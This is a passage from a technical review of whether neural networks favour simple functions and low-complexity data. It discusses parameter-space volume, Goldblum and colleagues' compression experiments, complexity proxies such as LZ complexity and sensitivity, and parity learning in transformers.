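The gap fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. All twelve gaps, measured across three architectures, two datasets, and gradient descent with and without small batches, were smaller at 600 images than at 30, though four widened between 300 and 600. The paper concludes that training's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

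Part of this narrowing may be because both methods improve with more training images. With 30 images from MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So whether the gap is closing depends partly on how one measures it, and 600 images are too few to settle what happens with a large training set.

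The paper cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues for the case with plenty of data. In many of their models, the most common accuracy among low-loss parameter settings matched or beat that of carefully tuned SGD, although in one example the effect vanished once the network was wide enough. Earlier, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) reported that the settings with the most volume had very high test accuracy when a small network learned to separate points on a spiral. These results support the volume hypothesis on some tasks, but they compare accuracies, not the functions themselves.

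Mingard and colleagues compared functions, and the correlation became much tighter as they went from 1,000 to 20,000 training images. But more data also leave fewer plausible functions, so any two learners that approach the right answer will learn similar functions. A prior matters most when many functions fit the data. The tests with 16 or 30 images come closest to this, and the prior predicted the results of training least well in those tests.

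### Biases that training adds

Peleg and Hein traced much of SGD's advantage to the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. Margins grew with width in networks trained by SGD but hardly changed in random ones. They cite a theorem that proves a similar preference in a simple case. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin. The two-input unit behaves this way if training continues, because w1 grows without limit while w2 stays fixed.

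A larger margin makes a function less sensitive to small changes in its input, which is one way random networks are already simple. So in these experiments, training seems to push further in the same direction as the prior. This doesn't always help, since trained networks did much worse than the Gaussian process when 20% of the labels were random.

The order of learning could add another bias. Pakman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise noise later. If training stops as soon as the network fits the data, it may keep a simple function that it reached early, regardless of how much of parameter space that function takes up. They also cite findings that large learning rates lead SGD to learn low-rank features, meaning that the network's internal signals vary in only a few independent directions. The Gaussian process in Mingard and colleagues'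 comparison cannot learn features, because the architecture fixes the similarity between any two inputs. It still closely matched SGD, which suggests that learning features made little difference when classifying digits as odd or even, but harder tasks may depend on it more.

Trained weights can also differ greatly from typical random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues observed that trained weights have a much smaller variance than the random weights that define the prior. In a ReLU network, this need not mean that training makes different functions more likely. The difference could matter much more in a tanh network, where the prior depends on the size of the weights.

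Two networks with equally good test accuracy can respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks trained on modular arithmetic with equally accurate networks sampled from the highest-volume regions of parameter space. After both had memorised some new, noisy data, accuracy on the original task stayed at about 95% for the sampled networks but dropped to about 75% for those trained with AdamW, a widely used relative of SGD. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, so they spread information over more directions.

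Training can also fail to find a function that the data single out. In the subset parity problem, the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. According to *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, a network can solve it with weights set by hand, but gradient-based learning cannot find the solution. A sampler that gave each of these parities some prior probability would settle on the right one after enough examples, though it might need impractically many guesses. The hypothesis covers only training runs that fit the data, so this failure does not contradict it. But the failure does limit the comparison with Solomonoff induction, which would learn such a parity because its program is short.

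### Language models and reinforcement learning

Mingard and colleagues' comparison requires a network that fits every training label and a test set small enough that the same labelling comes up repeatedly. Language models meet neither condition, because they assign probabilities to possible next words and their errors never reach zero, however long they are trained.

Scherlis and Belrose state a version of the hypothesis that does not require a perfect fit. It weights each parameter setting θ by

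ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ)),

where ρ is the prior density and L is the training loss. They think it is likely false that real training samples from exactly this distribution. A form of SGD with suitable added noise would do so in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. Ordinary SGD also distributes its results unevenly within a basin whose walls are steeper in some directions than in others. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training chooses *between* basins in proportion to their prior volume.

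They also suggest that this could explain why optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse than plain SGD. Equal steps in parameter space can change the function by very different amounts. Adam and similar optimisers partly correct for this, which may cancel some of the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume.

Their estimate for Pythia 31M does not test either version, because it gives only the volume around one trained language model. A test would also require measuring how often training ends in that region and in others of known size. Their finding that overfitted networks occupy smaller regions fits the weaker version, but it would also fit a training method that prefers large regions more or less strongly than in proportion to their volume.

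None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Extending the hypothesis to reinforcement learning would need more than a new formula for the loss, because the system's behaviour affects which data it sees, so there is no fixed training set S on which to condition the prior. When reinforcement learning starts from a trained language model, the starting weights are also not random, so the relevant prior would be the distribution of functions near that model, which could differ greatly from the P(f) of a random network.

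## Do networks prefer data of low Kolmogorov complexity?

The evidence so far is that a network with random parameters tends to compute a simple function. A second claim is about data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the claim is that compressible sequences get a disproportionate share of the probability. Neither claim implies the other. A model that gives every next token the same probability computes about the simplest function there is, yet text sampled from it is almost certainly incompressible. Conversely, a model could contain a huge table of arbitrary exceptions and still output mostly zeros.

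Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data tends to have low Kolmogorov complexity, that neural networks favour such data, and that this match lets a few general architectures work on many problems. The paper first appeared in 2023 and used language models from 2019 and 2020 (GPT-2 and GPT-3), so its measurements are now dated.

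### Real datasets are not typical datasets

No learner beats guessing when all labellings are equally likely. This result is called a no-free-lunch theorem, and David Wolpert proved a version of it in 1996. People often cite such theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs a method designed for it.

Goldblum and colleagues object to averaging evenly over all datasets. There are so few short programs that at most about one string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. The average is therefore almost entirely over noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

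Real datasets are far more compressible than uniformly random data. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to shrink a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB, including the code needed to unpack it. They put the chance of a uniformly random file compressing that far at less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. When they shuffled the collection before compressing it, the result was 837 MB, which shows that much of the saving depends on the order of the contents.

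Compressible data make learning possible but don't guarantee it. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a learner can beat guessing when Solomonoff's prior generates the problems, but called the result "extremely weak". In one of their examples, the inputs are the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first bit. A learner that picks the simplest function that fits the data will probably predict 0 everywhere if it sees only the first eight labels, which are all 0, and it will get the other eight wrong. If it sees a random selection of labels instead, it will probably find the right rule.

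### Compressing labels with a classifier

A trained classifier can show that a dataset's labels are compressible. Suppose two people both have the images, and one wants to send the other the labels. If they share a classifier p that gives each possible label a probability, a standard code can send the correct label y for image x in about −log2 p(y|x) bits. A label that the classifier gives a 90% chance costs 0.15 bits, and one that it gives a 1% chance costs 6.6. The sender must also describe the classifier, so for labels Y and images X

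K(Y|X) ≤ −Σ log2 p(y|x) + K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + c,

where the sum runs over all the images and c is a small constant.

For example, writing out the labels of 10,000 images in ten equally common classes takes about 33,200 bits. With a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe and gives every correct label a 90% probability, the total is about 11,500 bits.

Goldblum and colleagues also reverse the argument to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Uniformly random labels almost certainly have no short description. If a classifier much shorter than the labels predicted them noticeably better than chance, the classifier and the labels encoded using its predictions would together form a short description. So no such classifier exists, even for the labels it was trained on.

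An ordinary network takes far more space to store than the labels it predicts, so it can't be used to compress them. A million parameters at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, while the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take about 166,000. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used an existing method that lets training move the parameters only along a few hundred to a few thousand random directions, then rounds the resulting numbers coarsely. They also included about 2.5 KB of program code in the compressed size. The CIFAR-10 labels still compressed well, as did the labels of most of the tabular datasets they tried.

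### An image network reads tables

They then gave a convolutional network, an architecture designed for images, tables from unrelated fields such as online advertising and flight delays. Each feature in a row became a pixel, so neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The network still predicted the labels well.

A PAC-Bayes bound that allows for training errors turns a short description of a classifier h into a limit on its error:

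test error ≤ training error + √[(K_p(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here n is the number of training examples, K_p(h) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for h, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If a classifier compresses to 1,000 bits after training on 50,000 examples, its error rate on new examples is therefore at most 8.4 percentage points higher than on the training examples, with 99% confidence. For the tables, the bounds came close to the networks' actual errors. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for low complexity explains almost all of the network's success outside vision.

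The result supports the claim about data better than the claim about networks. Short classifiers exist for labels from very different fields, and one architecture can express them all. But the restricted training forced the classifiers to be short, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training favours short ones. The paper also reports that image networks prefer correct labels to random ones, but any successful learner would do the same in this test, since nothing can compress random labels.

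### GPT-3 and arithmetic sequences

To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues needed sequences of known complexity. They built a small language of arithmetic expressions from the number 2, the position i in the sequence, addition, multiplication and integer division. For instance, the expression (2 + i) × i has two operations and generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They listed all the small expressions to find the shortest one for each sequence. The length of that expression is the sequence's exact complexity, but only within this language, which cannot express most programs.

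Goldblum and colleagues cut each sequence off after 30 digits, fed it to GPT-3 models of several sizes, and added up the log-probabilities each model gave its digits. The average probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, which they describe as not far from Solomonoff's prior. Davinci, the largest model at 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than the much smaller Ada did.

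The test covers only the simple end of the scale. An expression with seven operations takes less than 30 bits to specify, while 30 random digits take about 100. Familiarity could also explain part of the slope, because GPT-3 learned from a huge collection of text, and people write even numbers and squares far more often than the sequences that longer formulas produce.

### GPT-2 before and after training

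Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with random weights, since an untrained model has not learned from any text. They used an even simpler language, in which the only instruction is to repeat a block of bits until the string is long enough. The complexity of a string is the length of its shortest repeating block, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. They generated a million ten-bit strings, with fresh random weights for each, and counted how often each of the 1,024 possible strings appeared. Strings with short blocks were exponentially more frequent. Untrained networks also predicted the next bit of low-complexity strings better than chance.

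For strings of 100 bits, the paper gives averages over 100,000 samples from each source:

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2 Base | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2 Medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2 Large | 46.34 |

The first figure fits the repeating-block measure. The last copy of the block may be cut short, so a sequence of coin flips scores slightly below 100 if it happens to end with the same few bits it began with. The average for coin flips is about 98.36.

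The paper reports extremely small p-values for both kinds of model, but with 100,000 samples even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Random weights lower the average by about 0.36, while trained weights lower it by 38 to 52. On this measure, the untrained network has at most 1% of the trained network's preference, so nearly all of that preference comes from pretraining. By a rough calculation, flips of a coin that lands heads about 65% of the time would lower the average as much as random weights do.

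The measure also cannot distinguish a preference for short programs from a preference for repetition. A string of ninety-nine 0s followed by a single 1 has a very short program, but its shortest repeating block is the whole string, so it scores 100, the maximum. Goldblum and colleagues may be right to treat repetition as one example of a broader preference for low complexity, but a model that merely tended to repeat tokens would produce the same results. GPT-2's design might cause such a tendency even without training. It uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score candidates for the next one, and its residual connections carry the last token's vector forward, which could give that token an advantage. The test on arithmetic sequences could have separated the two explanations, but the paper reports it only for trained models.

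Teney and colleagues found low complexity in random transformers using a similar test, with LZ complexity as the measure. They prompted GPT-2 with one random token, always took the most probable next token, and averaged the complexity of 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, each generated with fresh random weights. The low complexity is not explained just by the output being deterministic. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and if each one led to an arbitrary fixed successor, only about one sequence in ten would return to an earlier token within 100 steps. So the architecture also contributes, by an amount that depends on the activation function, as in simpler networks. Tanh and sine gave more complex sequences than GPT-2's default, and ReLU gave simpler ones. LZ complexity is also much lower for repetitive sequences, so this test does not settle what kind of simplicity the networks favour.

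Random weights can be useful for language without being the source of a preference for data of low Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes transformers in which training changed only the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, while the layers in between stayed random. These models wrote largely grammatical, on-topic stories, though they predicted text significantly worse than fully trained models and needed to be comparatively wide to match them. Because the embeddings were trained on stories, the experiment cannot show what the random layers would favour on their own.

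Evidence from newer models is indirect. *The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) measured how far the next-token probabilities of Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.3 and Mamba2 are from uniform, on a scale from 0 (uniform) to 1 (certain). The three transformers scored about 0.30 on empty or meaningless prompts and about 0.34 on meaningful ones. Hryszko concludes that most of the unevenness comes from the learned weights rather than the prompt. But an uneven distribution over tokens need not produce compressible sequences in any interesting sense, because common words alone would make it uneven. The paper also did not compare these models with untrained ones. The absolute values are puzzling too, since a score of 0.34 would mean that Llama-3.3 is as uncertain on meaningful prompts as if it were choosing evenly among more than 2,000 tokens.

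A trained model's preference can also reflect people's habits rather than program length. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, when asked for coin flips, produces "subjectively random" sequences, which look random to people but differ statistically from real coin flips.

### Training networks to predict like Solomonoff

Training might give networks Solomonoff's preferences over data even if they do not start with them. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues wrote a universal programming language with seven instructions, ran random programs in it, and trained networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The outputs follow a version of Solomonoff's prior, limited to 1,000 steps of computation and 256 symbols. A network that predicts such data as well as possible must reproduce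 this prior. Reaching that optimum requires that the network can represent the prior and that training can find it, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

Each network trained on 64 million sequences. Larger networks predicted better, and prediction got harder as the program behind a sequence got longer. All the networks made fewer errors than an upper limit on the errors Solomonoff's method would make, but this does not show how close they came to that method, because the limit is loose. It counts only the program that generated each sequence, shortened where possible, whereas Solomonoff's prior adds up every program with the same output. On a simpler family of sources, where the best possible predictor is computable, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched that predictor.

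The networks trained on random programs also did better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks they had never seen, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, though Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as small. Transformers usually did badly on sequences longer than those they had trained on, but LSTMs did better.

The need for this training counts against a strong version of the claim about data. If a random network already gave sequences roughly Solomonoff's probabilities, it would not need millions of examples to learn them. A trained network's preferences depend largely on its data, since the same training method would teach a network to favour no sequence over another if the examples were coin flips.

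The need for training is consistent with the claim about functions, because the two cases involve different learners. In the earlier experiments, learning means changing the weights to fit a dataset, and P(f) describes which functions this is likely to produce. Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted a trained network that learns from a sequence while reading it, with its weights fixed. Their theory assumes unlimited training data, which makes the initial bias irrelevant. For limited data, they consider an initial bias towards simple functions "greatly convenient".

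Goldblum and colleagues note that even a trained transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, which prevents it from carrying out many algorithms that have short programs.

Other researchers are trying to teach such preferences through synthetic data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) generates sequences from grids of cells that change according to rules set by small random networks, and selects sequences by how well gzip compresses them. It studies whether training on these sequences teaches a model computational habits that carry over to language.

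### Which features does a compressor learn?

Label compression also leads to a prediction about what a network will learn from ambiguous data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as someone who wants the shortest total description of N labels:

total cost = L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and it is counted only once. A model that predicts better saves bits on every label. With few examples, the model with the shortest description gives the smallest total, even if it predicts poorly. As N grows, a more complex model that predicts better eventually saves more bits on the labels than its longer description adds. Solomonoff's approach makes the same trade-off. If the prior weight of p is 2^(-L(p)), the total number of bits is minus the logarithm of p's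 weight after seeing the data.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to say whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Colour therefore leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If the rule for shape took 1,000 bits more to describe than the rule for colour, using shape would give a shorter combined description of the rule and the labels after about 1,230 images. The networks did rely on colour when data were scarce and on shape when they had more.

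In another experiment, more data made the networks less robust. The label disagreed with the digit in 15% of the images. Green stood for the small digits in half of the images and for the large ones in the other half. A strip of pixels at the edge contained one of 100 patterns, which showed which meaning applied. A network that memorised what each pattern meant could therefore predict every label from the colour. The networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of training data but switched to the patterns when they had a lot, and so learned a rule that would fail if the patterns changed. A preference for simplicity can thus encourage a shortcut or protect against one, depending on whether the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule.

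Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. All the tests used small networks with two hidden layers, because estimating L(p) requires training a new network for each of many dataset sizes.

That estimate also determines what "simple" means here. Marty and colleagues train the same kind of network on data in which only one feature is informative, and add up its extra prediction errors until it has learned the feature. A feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The high correlation shows that learning speeds measured separately can predict which feature the network prefers when several are informative. This is useful, but it does not show that the preferred feature has a short program. Subset parity, which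 gradient-based training fails to learn, would count as extremely complex on this measure despite its short program.

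## How well do the complexity proxies stand in for Kolmogorov complexity?

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so every measured link between probability and complexity relies on a proxy. Each proxy detects one kind of regularity and misses others. The choice of proxy matters mainly when proxies disagree about a function, because it then determines whether the function counts as simple.

### What each proxy detects

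LZ complexity detects repeated stretches in the table of outputs. Entropy only measures how uneven the numbers of 0s and 1s are. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried three other measures on their seven-input networks:

- **Boolean expression length.** They used a standard algorithm to write each function as a short list of AND terms joined by ORs, and counted the operations.
- **Generalisation complexity.** This is the chance that flipping one random input bit changes the output, plus the chance that flipping two does. The one-flip part is the average sensitivity that researchers also measured in random transformers.
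- **Critical sample ratio.** For on/off inputs, this is the fraction of inputs where at least one single flip changes the output.

The table applies the definitions to five functions of seven inputs. Majority outputs 1 if at least four inputs are on, and parity outputs 1 if an odd number are on.

| Measure | Always 0 | Copy the last input | Majority | Parity | Typical random function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
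| LZ complexity | 7 | 21 | 70 | 91 | about 150 |
| Entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| ANDs and ORs needed | 0 | 0 | 139 | 447 | fewer than 447 |
| Average sensitivity | 0 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Generalisation complexity | 0 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Critical sample ratio | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 |

"Always 0" is simple by every measure, but the other four functions all have the same entropy. The critical sample ratio is at its maximum for "copy the last input", because flipping the last bit always changes the output. This is a serious weakness, since the test on 1,000 photographs relied on a version of this ratio.

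Low entropy guarantees a fairly short formula. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that a function of n inputs that outputs 1 for t of the 2^n input combinations needs fewer than 2 × n × min(t, 2^n − t) logical operations. For seven inputs and five ones, the limit is 70. For 64 ones it is 896, which is uninformative because any function of seven inputs needs at most 447 operations. High entropy therefore gives almost no information about complexity.

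The proxies disagree most about parity. Parity's Boolean expression is as long as any function's, because the algorithm can only merge terms for inputs that differ in one bit, and no two inputs that give a 1 do. If the formula can use exclusive or (XOR), six operations are enough. Generalisation complexity gives parity the same score as a random function, because flipping one input bit always changes the output and flipping two never does.

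### The order of the inputs, and the digits of π

LZ complexity is the only measure in the table that depends on how we order the inputs. The order has to be simple, because otherwise it could contain all the information about the function. If we listed all the inputs with output 0 first, the output string of every balanced function would be 64 zeros followed by 64 ones.

Listing the inputs in a different simple order hardly changes K, since a short program can convert one order into another, but it can change the LZ score considerably. In a Gray code, a standard ordering where each input differs from the previous one by a single bit, parity's output alternates (010101…). This lowers its LZ score from 91 to 21, which is also the score for copying the last bit of each input when the inputs are in numerical order.

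Pseudorandom strings, such as the digits of π, have short programs but high LZ scores. If networks often computed such functions, the plots would show functions with high probability and high LZ complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found none, and they take this as some evidence that networks don't often compute such functions. Their inference is reasonable for the most frequent functions, but the plots don't include any others.

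A proxy can also be too coarse. Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that strings of n bits have about n levels of complexity, so a measure with fewer levels gives some strings of different complexity the same score. The LZ score of a 128-bit string moves in steps of 3.5, which leaves only about 40 levels. Some of the spread in probability among strings with the same score may therefore come from real differences in complexity.

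### Parity on seven inputs

With its inputs listed in numerical order, parity's truth table is the first 128 bits of the Thue-Morse sequence. A very short program can print these bits by starting with 0 and, in each of seven rounds, appending a copy of the string with every bit flipped (0, 01, 0110, 01101001, and so on).

The LZ algorithm splits the 128 bits into 13 words. The first eight are 0, 1, 10, 100, 1100, 1011, 010010 and 110011, and the other five are 14, 12, 28, 24 and 23 bits long. Reversing the string flips every bit, which doesn't affect the word count, so the score is 7 × 13 = 91.

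For a 128-bit table, which has 7 inputs, parity has an LZ complexity of 91. A random string scores about 150, and a function that copies the last input scores 21. The gap between parity and a random table is much wider for longer tables, because each extra input doubles the table but adds only two words to the LZ dictionary. Parity's score for n inputs is n × (2n − 1), so for 20 inputs it is 780, compared with about a million for a random table. At 128 bits, however, a researcher who relied on LZ complexity would class parity as moderately complex and wouldn't be surprised to find it rare.

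How rare it is depends on the network. A single threshold unit never computes it, random LSTMs compute it far more often than random transformers do, and in wide ReLU networks its probability shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs.

Parity is also hard to learn from examples. The tanh networks with five inputs did worse than chance on the inputs they hadn't seen, which parity's sensitivity explains. Changing any one bit of an input flips its label, so a learner that expects similar inputs to have the same label will tend to guess wrong.

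None of this violates the simplicity-bias bound, which even a probability of zero satisfies, but the full coding theorem also sets a minimum. To specify parity on n inputs, one needs a fixed program and the number n, which takes about log2(n) + 2 log2(log2(n)) bits in a form that marks its own end. The universal distribution therefore gives parity a probability of at least

c / (n × (log2 n)²),

where c is a constant that depends on the universal machine. A probability that shrinks exponentially with n falls below this minimum eventually, whatever the value of c. So the prior of wide ReLU networks can't match the universal distribution from both sides. Better proxies wouldn't help, because this argument uses program length itself.

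### Tests that separate the proxies

Functions with few 1s or few 0s score low on both entropy and LZ complexity, so entropy alone might explain generalisation. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by using only target functions with exactly 64 ones. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on 64 examples drawn with replacement, and measured the error over all 128 inputs. These examples contain about 50 different inputs on average, so a learner that fits them and guesses the rest would get about 30% of all inputs wrong.

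Error still varied considerably between targets, and it rose with LZ complexity. Entropy can't explain this, since it was the same for every target. But error also rose with generalisation complexity, so the test doesn't show whether the networks preferred compressible tables or functions that are insensitive to small changes in their input.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also found evidence that LZ complexity does not exactly measure what their networks favour. The networks generalised better than an unbiased learner even on some targets with maximal LZ complexity, but did no better, or did worse, on truly random targets. The researchers conclude that the networks' bias "captures a notion of complexity stronger than LZ".

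The result may have a less interesting explanation, because they obtained the targets by drawing random parameters for the same network that they then trained. A target drawn from a network's own prior is likely to be one that the network favours, whatever its bias is. If networks preferred functions with low sensitivity, for example, the targets would tend to have low sensitivity and the networks would still generalise on them. The result shows that LZ complexity misses something that affects how well the network generalises, but it doesn't show that the missing part is closer to program length.

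### Do networks just prefer low sensitivity?

Alaskandarani and Dingle compared strings with equal LZ scores in four maps that did not involve neural networks. In three of them, strings that switched more often between 0 and 1 tended to be less probable, with correlations as strong as −0.95 in one group. The fourth map, random polynomial curves, showed no such trend. Neural networks might similarly favour smooth functions, a bias that only partly overlaps with one towards short programs.

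*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers a theory of where such a preference could come from in transformers. It measures a function's sensitivity as the average number of single-bit flips that change the output. For n input bits, this is n for parity, about √n for majority and 1 for copying one bit. Attention averages over many positions, so in a transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by only about 1/n. Layer normalisation can amplify this change because it divides each signal by its spread, which can be tiny. A transformer therefore needs very large weights or extreme amplification to compute parity on long inputs.

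Extreme amplification is fragile, since small random changes to the parameters usually make the spread less tiny. Hahn and Rofin prove that for a transformer with outputs of −1 and +1, the average squared change in output after a tiny random change to the parameters is at least

(average sensitivity) / n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width),

in the limit of long inputs. For parity, the first term is 1, so even a tiny change will usually ruin the function if the input is long enough. For copying an input, it is 1/n, which shrinks to zero. Transformers that compute highly sensitive functions therefore occupy only a small volume of parameter space, and training has to find a very narrow minimum of the loss.

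They tested this on transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Among the runs that learned their function, the sharpness of the minimum (how quickly the predictions change as the parameters move) rose steadily with input length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the average of the bits, and hardly rose with length. In another experiment, transformers saw part of the table of a random ten-bit function and filled in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the original ones, and new transformers trained to compute the completed functions ended up in flatter minima.

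Their most useful result for comparing proxies is that sharpness stayed low, even for inputs of around 300 bits, when a transformer computed parity in intermediate steps. It wrote down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, so each step depended on only two values. These steps turn parity from very hard to easy, although its shortest program stays the same. Program length alone therefore can't explain the change, but the sensitivity of each step can. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication and finding the median as other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length.

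Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on functions that depend on only a few of the input bits, such as the parity of four bits out of 40. With 10% of the labels wrong, the transformers generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs overfitted. On parity over all the bits, however, recurrent networks do well and transformers struggle. Both kinds of parity have short programs, but they differ in average sensitivity. Only 4 of the 40 possible bit flips change the four-bit parity, whereas every flip changes the full parity.

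A preference for low sensitivity can also hurt when the noise is in the inputs instead of the labels. According to *Trapped by simplicity*, the best predictor for noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the true function, at least for random functions of a few bits. A transformer that minimises its error on the noisy data tends to learn the less sensitive function. LSTMs also fail on this task, but because they overfit. For functions with inputs other than bits, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites evidence that lower sensitivity is associated with flatter minima and better robustness.

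For functions on Boolean inputs, low sensitivity and low frequency are closely related. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits, and a parity over more bits has a higher frequency. Hahn and Rofin note that average sensitivity equals the average size of these subsets, weighted by their squared coefficients. So evidence that networks favour low-sensitivity functions is also evidence that they favour low-frequency ones, and vice versa.

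But average sensitivity isn't the whole answer even for transformers. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the inputs on which *no* single flip changes the output. They prove that for sufficiently long inputs, random transformers almost surely compute functions with many such inputs. With N for the length of the input, D for the width and L for the number of layers, a function occupies zero volume of parameter space if it has fewer than

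N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

of these inputs. Parity has none, but neither does "copy the first input", although its average sensitivity is only 1 and its program is about as short as programs get. Majority has exponentially many, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it occupies a positive volume. (The fraction of inputs that no flip affects is 1 minus the critical sample ratio, so the ratio's odd verdict on copying may matter for transformers after all.)

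This seems to contradict Hahn and Rofin, who say that transformers learn functions like "copy the first input" well. The results differ because Kövér and colleagues require one fixed setting of the parameters to work for inputs of every length, with a fixed margin of confidence. At moderate lengths, their theorem may rule out nothing. For a model as wide and deep as LLaMA 7B, an early Meta language model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the threshold is about N^59 for inputs of N bits. That exceeds the number of possible inputs until N reaches about 535, so the theorem rules out nothing for tables of 128 bits. Hahn and Rofin's theorem also concerns long inputs, and it describes the loss landscape rather than the course of training.

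### Data that would decide

Suppose random networks favoured only low sensitivity, so that a less sensitive function was always at least as probable as a more sensitive one. With seven binary inputs, about 2 × 10^13 functions output 1 for nine or fewer of the 128 input combinations, and all of them are less sensitive than "copy the last input". Each would have to be at least as probable as copying, and the total can't exceed 1, so the probability of copying would be at most 5 × 10^(-14). If "copy the last input" appears even a few times in ten billion random networks, they must favour something besides low sensitivity.

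Small random LSTMs computed parity far more often than they would have if all functions were equally likely. This could not happen if only sensitivity mattered, because parity and its opposite are the most sensitive functions of five bits, so no function would be less probable than parity. But an LSTM can track parity with a single bit of memory that it flips whenever it reads a 1. How easily a network can compute a function therefore depends on how the network works, which neither sensitivity nor LZ complexity takes into account.

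The tanh networks with five inputs, by contrast, give some evidence that sensitivity matters beyond program length, though only two functions were compared. The networks generalised when the target was to copy the second-to-last input, but not when it was to check whether the last two inputs are equal. Both functions have low LZ complexity, but the second is twice as sensitive.

A better experiment would extend the fixed-entropy test by choosing targets with the same number of ones and the same average sensitivity, but different LZ complexity. The targets would have to come from a source other than the network's own prior. If error still rose with LZ complexity, the networks would have to favour some regularity beyond low sensitivity. If it didn't, the correlation with LZ complexity would probably be a side effect of a preference for low sensitivity. Even a rise in error wouldn't show that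 the networks favour short programs, because functions with low LZ complexity may also depend on fewer inputs.

### Simple according to which language?

Sterkenburg disputes that any of these proxies measures simplicity as such. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which more probable objects get shorter codewords, as in the proof of the simplicity-bias bound. We could therefore give each function f a codeword of about −log2 P(f) bits, and by that measure every network, including the chaotic ones that generalise badly, would favour simple functions. The claim that a network favours simplicity is trivial unless we specify a description method and have some reason for choosing it.

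Kolmogorov complexity doesn't determine whether a single 128-bit function is simple either, because the answer depends on which universal machine we choose. One machine could have the function's table built in and print it from a one-bit program, while another could need a million-bit program to print the same table.

Sterkenburg makes a similar point about the claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a resource limit that make the method count as an approximation. The claim therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies the machine. He accepts that some networks have a prior resembling that of a popular compression algorithm, and that this is interesting and possibly important. He thinks it should be the starting point for asking which kinds of data the bias helps on.

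The objection affects nearly all the sampling experiments, which use tables of a single short length. The argument about parity on n inputs is unaffected because it concerns a whole family of functions and holds for every universal machine.

Mingard and colleagues partly address the worry that simplicity bias might be tied to LZ complexity itself by pointing out that approaches based on entropy, sensitivity and direct calculation all show the same bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that probability also correlates with Boolean expression length, generalisation complexity and the critical sample ratio. Nobody designed these measures to fit a particular network's prior, so their agreement isn't circular, as it would be with a code built from P(f). This agreement makes it unlikely that the bias is an artefact of one compression algorithm.

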